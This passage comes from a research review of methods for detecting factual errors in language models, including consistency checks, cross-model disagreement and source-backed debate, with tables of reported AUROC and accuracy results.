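In one such exchange, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. Asking for the number of edges would not have exposed the mistake, because both solids have 12. Asking for the number of faces might have, because an octahedron has eight, and by Euler's formula a convex solid with 12 edges and eight faces must have six vertices. An examiner has few rules like this for checking a claim about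 a date.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, reported results separately for repeated and varying errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Detection method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
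|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy does poorly here almost by definition, because errors that never vary have an entropy close to zero. The drop in the other rows is more informative, since those methods do not compare samples. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. They tested models of up to 72 billion parameters. If this trend has continued in larger models, consistency checks will miss a larger share of today's best models' errors.

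The frequency of repeated errors depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama 3 model gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors. Errors recur much more often among answers to which a model assigns a probability of at least 95%. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 68.4% of these errors recurred when the models were sampled again.

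Huang and colleagues trace many of these errors to post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. They tested five open models on about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training, and the number of near-certain errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 50 to 1,768. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The 0.51 probably describes only near-certain answers, because Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 also came from post-trained models. Even after post-training, near-certain errors made up only about 5–16% of all errors.

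A model can repeat an error because of a strong association rather than a false statement in its training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with him. They separated such errors from guesses by blocking the influence of the person's name inside the model and measuring how much the output changed. For Llama 3 8B, the probability of the answer distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but it distinguished errors of association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance.

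Errors of association were also more common on well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 14% of answers about the most-viewed, while guesses fell from 94% to 34%. A consistency check may therefore work best on obscure subjects, where models mostly guess. But Huang and colleagues' near-certain errors were most frequent on subjects of low to moderate popularity, so the risky answers can't be identified by popularity alone.

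Asking a model about related facts might expose some errors that repeating the same question cannot. A model that always names Chicago as the city where Obama was born may still correctly name Hawaii as the state. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers some evidence that models often have the relevant knowledge. Each of its questions required a choice between two scientists, and two direct questions tested the facts needed for that choice. In 60.7% of the cases where one version of Claude chose wrongly, it had answered both direct questions correctly. An examiner that asked those direct questions could have shown that the answers contradicted the choice.

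*Cross-Examiner* (2025) automates the questioning further. It extracts simple statements from a model's explanation, writes yes-or-no questions about them, and works out which answers would be consistent with the explanation. But a model would also pass this test if its false answers were consistent with its explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how many repeated errors cross-examination catches.

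### What a second model adds

In *LM vs LM*, the examiner asks questions and gives a verdict but never answers the original question itself. When ChatGPT or GPT-3 examined itself, the examiner had the same knowledge as the model it examined. ChatGPT's recall was no higher when it examined LLaMA-7B (74–77%) than when it examined itself, so these results don't show that using a different model as the examiner helps.

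A different model can help more directly by answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is a much stricter test than the multiple-choice comparisons that revealed correlated errors, because Llama had to give the same wrong answer every time. The other 90.4% include questions on which Llama gave a different wrong answer or varying answers, so it could not necessarily have corrected Qwen on them.

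*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model kept giving the same answer, other models disagreed with it more often if the answer was wrong. Disagreement between models was therefore most useful for detecting errors that a model repeated consistently.

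The second model can check an answer without writing anything. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had it read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to each word. In their example, Llama 3 8B says the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns the wrong year a low probability. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the results they highlight are mixed. When Llama 3 8B checked a smaller Llama model, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, but when it checked Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.75, below the 0.82 obtained from Qwen's own uncertainty.

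*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimates the best error detection possible from comparing a model's answers with one another. Existing methods performed almost as well as a neural network trained to make the best use of those comparisons. Adding answers from a second model improved detection, even when the second model was weaker. To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose consulting the second model only when the first is moderately inconsistent. If the first model's answers agree closely, the procedure accepts them, so the second model never checks a false date that the first gives every time.

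## Debate with access to sources and tools

A source can settle the dispute over Fleming's date. A critic with an article that dates the discovery to 1928 can compare the sentence with the article and reject "1938" without having to remember the year. A judge can make the same comparison, so it no longer has to guess which debater is more reliable. This works only if the article is right and a search can find it. When sources conflict, as in Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, the judge again has to choose between competing claims.

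Access to sources makes debate harder to justify, because a single model can read them too. Debate is worth using only if it detects factual errors better than one model with the same sources and amount of computation, and few studies have made that comparison.

### Wrong terms in clinical notes

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate system that checks clinical notes for plausible but wrong medical terms, such as "methotrexate" written in place of the diabetes drug "metformin". A model first splits the note into three to five search queries. Two copies of the model then act as experts. One receives the five best passages from the Mayo Clinic's website, and the other receives five from WebMD, a consumer health site. Using separate sources makes it less likely that one bad page will mislead both experts.

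Each expert decides whether the note contains a wrong term, names the term and proposes the right one. It is told to presume that the note is correct unless the error is obvious. If the experts agree on the verdict and on both terms, they skip the argument. Otherwise, each reads the other's case and writes a reply, using the passages it already has.

The judge's prompt does not include the note. The judge reads the experts' arguments and up to ten new passages, and checks each expert's claims against the other expert's source. A program then applies fixed rules that can overturn the verdict. Most of these rules change "error" to "no error", for example when neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement. But if both experts independently find an error and supply both terms, their agreement overrides the judge.

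The test set contained 597 notes, and medical experts had inserted errors into 311 of them. The table shows results for GPT-4o without worked examples in the prompt, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Faulty notes flagged (of 311) | Sound notes flagged (of 286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 58.6% | 181 | 117 |
| One model with WebMD passages | 57.8% | 193 | 134 |
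| Debate without sources | 55.3% | 270 | 226 |
| BLUEmed | 67.7% | 193 | 75 |

Without sources, the debaters objected to most notes, including 79% of the correct ones. BLUEmed found the same number of faulty notes as a single model with WebMD but raised 59 fewer false alarms. Its fixed rules mostly remove flags, so the rules, rather than the debate, could account for part of this difference. The researchers did not measure the rules' effect separately.

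The comparison between BLUEmed and single models was also unequal. Each single model had one website and one attempt, while BLUEmed had both websites and made four to six model calls, costing about $0.04 per note. A fairer test would give one model the passages from both sites and use its most common answer over several attempts.

Worked examples raised BLUEmed's accuracy to 69.1%, which the researchers consider too low for use without a clinician's review. With the newer GPT-5.2, the system scored 59.6% without examples and 61.5% with them, lower than with GPT-4o in both cases.

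General sources are also of limited help in this task. A medical website can show that methotrexate is an unlikely treatment for the condition in the note, but not which drug the patient took, so the experts still have to infer that the word is wrong.

### Unsupported statements in summaries

A summary is easier to check because the text it summarises is the source. *MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided the task into detecting unsupported sentences, explaining what is wrong with them and correcting the summary. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each step, alone and in pairs. The paired models could read each other's answers and revise their own for up to ten rounds.

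One summary in their data said that Scotland would vote on independence on 18 September. The source mentioned the vote but not the date, so human annotators marked the date as unsupported, although it was correct. A critic that removes the date brings the summary closer to the source but deletes a true statement.

In the table, the detection score is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. The criticism score is the share of unsupported sentences where the critic identified the same error as a human annotator. The correction score is the average support for the corrected summary's sentences, as measured by an automatic checker. The original summaries scored 78.3 on this measure.

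| Models | Detection, interviews | Detection, meetings | Criticism | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| Claude | 72.7 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 82.8 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 84.9 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 83.4 |

Pairing different models improved detection by 1.6 and 2.5 points over Claude alone, but pairing copies of one model did not improve it. In the other two steps, the pairs performed about the same as the better single model.

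Critics failed mostly because unsupported sentences went undetected, so better arguments about the errors already found would have recovered few of the others. When the researchers told critics which sentences were unsupported, the critics identified the right error at least 95% of the time. When the critics had to rely on the models' own detection, the rate was 67–70%, mainly because the models had missed 29% of the unsupported sentences.

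The figures for pairs in the last two columns come from models choosing among finished critiques or corrections. When the models rewrote their own critiques after reading the others', they identified the right error less often (62–68%). Two copies of Claude also produced worse corrections this way (79.1 instead of 82.5), but two copies of GPT-4o did slightly better (85.2 instead of 84.9).

Wan and colleagues combined the arrangements they judged best for each step and compared the result with GPT-4o doing all three steps alone. The automatic score rose from 79.2 to 82.4 on interviews, from 86.6 to 87.4 on meetings and from 80.5 to 81.5 on a third set of dialogues. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4o did not get the same amount of computation. The score can also rise when a model deletes a doubtful sentence, as it could in Du and colleagues' biographies.

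### Debate against one model with the same documents

Claims about the world are harder to verify because the evidence is scattered across many pages, and some of it may be out of date. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. A single-model system rejected the claim based on a figure from 2008, although its search had also returned a newer page that supported it. In the paper's own system, two debaters receive the same evidence, and one defends the claim while the other attacks it. A moderator sums up each round and gives a verdict at the end.

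This system was 3.0% more accurate than existing methods when it had the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, and 1.8% more accurate with evidence from an automatic search. The untrained moderator struggled with long debates and sometimes conformed, so He and colleagues trained it on model-generated debates. The published gains therefore include the effects of both the training and the debate.

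An objection can also give a debater something new to search for. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one debater searches a Wikipedia database and the other searches the live web. After each round, each debater can change its search terms in response to what the other wrote. If one cites the year 1928, for instance, the other can search for it. Tool-MAD was up to 5.5% more accurate than the strongest earlier debate system in the comparison, but this result doesn't show whether debaters search better than one model that searches equally often.

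*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an equal comparison. Every checker received the same passages for each of 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Most claims came with eight passages, a mixture of relevant evidence and distractors written for other claims. Checkers could not search for more, and had to decide whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted with each other or were insufficient.

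In one of the checkers, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger separately proposed quotations for or against the claim, and a program checked that the quotations were in the passages. An auditor then read each quotation without knowing which role had proposed it or what it was supposed to show. If the auditor's reading matched the proposer's, the program could count the quotation towards a verdict. If no quotation passed, the Tribunal gave no verdict, which counted as "insufficient". The advocate and challenger never replied to each other, so the procedure is closer to one-way criticism than to a full debate.

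The table compares the Tribunal with simpler uses of Qwen 3.5, an open model.

| Checker | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model, one reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, one reading | 156 | 3,824 |
| 9-billion-parameter model, vote over five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion-parameter models | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict if it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 |

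Even with a single reading as a fallback, the Tribunal gave one fewer correct verdict than a vote that used slightly fewer tokens. Without the fallback, it did much worse, mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which a single reading had judged correctly. When the Tribunal did give a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for definite verdicts from a single reading.

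Changing the model used to propose quotations altered whether the result was correct on only 8–10% of claims. About as many changed when the researchers had the 9-billion-parameter model read the passages five times in different orders. Changing the size of the auditor's model altered whether the result was correct on 19–20% of claims. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore describe the Tribunal as close to a second judge that reads one quotation at a time.

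The larger model's poor score came more from caution than from misreading. One claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while the larger one answered that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers had developed the prompt on the smaller model, so another prompt might have changed the ranking.

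Comparisons on other tasks give similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three debaters over three rounds beat a single small model by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test taken without sources. The lead disappeared when the single model gave nine separate answers and a vote decided the final one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts. Pavlíček and colleagues report that one model was best or tied for best when every system had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The other systems caught up only when the researchers heavily corrupted the text.

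No published study seems to show that models that answer one another's arguments beat a single model with the same documents and budget. The Tribunal experiment used small models with written reasoning turned off, so stronger debaters might do better. Tools can help even if debate does not, as Parmar and colleagues found with a critic that ran code.

### When the critic is wrong

Objections contain factual errors too. A critic may complain that an answer omits something it includes, or attack a statement the author never made.

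For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students spent 244 hours comparing human reviews of 40 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with the papers themselves. They found that 15.2% of the reviewers' complaints were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

Eight models then tried to identify the same mistakes. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.48 for GPT-5. Disagreements arose mainly because models misunderstood a review or agreed with a minority of the annotators. The annotators often disagreed with each other too. Even after members rechecked their largest disagreements, the median group scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

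Agreement improved when models checked a complaint one premise at a time. For example, the complaint "the method is impractical because it needs labelled data" has a stated premise that the method needs such data and an unstated one that the data are hard to obtain. Checking premises separately raised GPT-5's F1 on reasoned complaints from 0.22 to 0.48. The human labels also changed, from ratings of whole complaints to ratings of premises, which may explain some of the gain.

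Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the labels fixed in *PremiseCheck*. They collected 9,267 review comments on 217 papers, including some comments by AI reviewers. Factual errors were rarer here, at 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% on natural-science papers. These rates exclude questions that the reviewed paper had already answered, which *ReviewScore* counted.

Reading a whole paper to check each comment is expensive. In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 rewrites a comment as explicit premises without seeing the paper. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a probability instead of text, then checks each premise against the paper. The comment receives the score of its weakest premise. One reviewer complained that the researchers had tested a method only on Gopher, a model that outsiders could not use. The paper also reported results for a public model, so the premise that they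 had tested only Gopher was false.

The table gives each checker's AUROC for telling false comments from accurate ones (0.5 is chance).

| Checker | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural science | Cost (language processing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Jev checks whole comments | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 2% |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 reasons first | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 51% |
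| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 25% |

Splitting comments into premises raised Jev from chance to the level of GPT-5.5 on language-processing papers, but the best scores in the table are still well below 1. Of the 5% of those comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, only about 10–14% contained an error, two to three times the average of 4.8%. An author that automatically ignored all of these comments would therefore mostly ignore accurate ones.

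Song and colleagues intend the flags for people, who can look up one disputed premise instead of rereading the paper. They simulated a person reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper. When the system checked all of a review's comments together, this reading exposed an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 alone checked the comments the same way.

Checking all the comments in one call also made GPT-5.5 cheaper. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 on language-processing papers at 8% of the original cost, while PremiseCheck scored 0.69 at 20%. Averaging the two methods' rankings scored highest, at 0.72, for 28% of the original cost. Neither *ReviewScore* nor *PremiseCheck* tested whether removing false objections improves a debate.

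### Missing, misread and misleading documents

A debate with sources can still fail because a model misreads the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict in a companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. When the search used a small collection built around the evidence that human annotators had used, one search returned all the annotators' evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the wrong final verdict on 56 of those 226 claims.

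One of those claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicted it and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A critic that read the reasoning could have caught the model's mistake without searching further.

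Automatic safeguards caused other errors. One rule required an extra check of any claim that reported somebody's words. It overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. The program also applied the rule to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because it mistook "states" for a verb.

Other errors may be harder to correct because the debaters share them. The researchers gave ten models from eight families the same passages for 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models failed to reach a definite verdict. The researchers did not check whether the passages for those 26 claims contained enough evidence, and some may not have. Even so, a debate among these models about one of those claims would often have started with most of them undecided.

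Accuracy fell by 17–29 percentage points when the researchers replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or a large web archive. On claims that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute, correct verdicts fell from 49 of 65 to 14. The small collections had often contained nothing on the subject, which made "not enough information" an easy answer. With related pages available, the model usually gave a definite verdict even though the pages didn't settle the claim.

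Of the 99 claims from professional fact-checkers, only 39 had all of the fact-checkers' cited pages in the archive. More searching could not recover the missing pages. On these claims, a model that chose its own searches did not clearly do better than a single search, though it used about ten times as many model calls.

In the Tribunal experiment, the researchers also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the Tribunal on 38, each with a genuine quotation. Of the Tribunal's 38 verdicts, 28 were right, perhaps because some of the passages were in fact relevant to the claim.

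One claim in that test was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. As evidence against it, the advocate and challenger both quoted a passage saying that a different story came from a prank website called React 365. The auditor agreed, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. Checking the quotation did not catch the mistake, because the passage was quoted accurately.

Tool-MAD has a similar weakness because it scores each debater partly by how many of its statements the retrieved documents support, so a debater that repeats a misprint from its source can score perfectly. Giving debaters separate sources, as BLUEmed does, provides some protection. Suppose two reference sites each have a 5% chance of giving the wrong year for a discovery. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If one site copied the year from the other, both will be wrong 5% of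 the time, and the second debater will appear to confirm the mistake.
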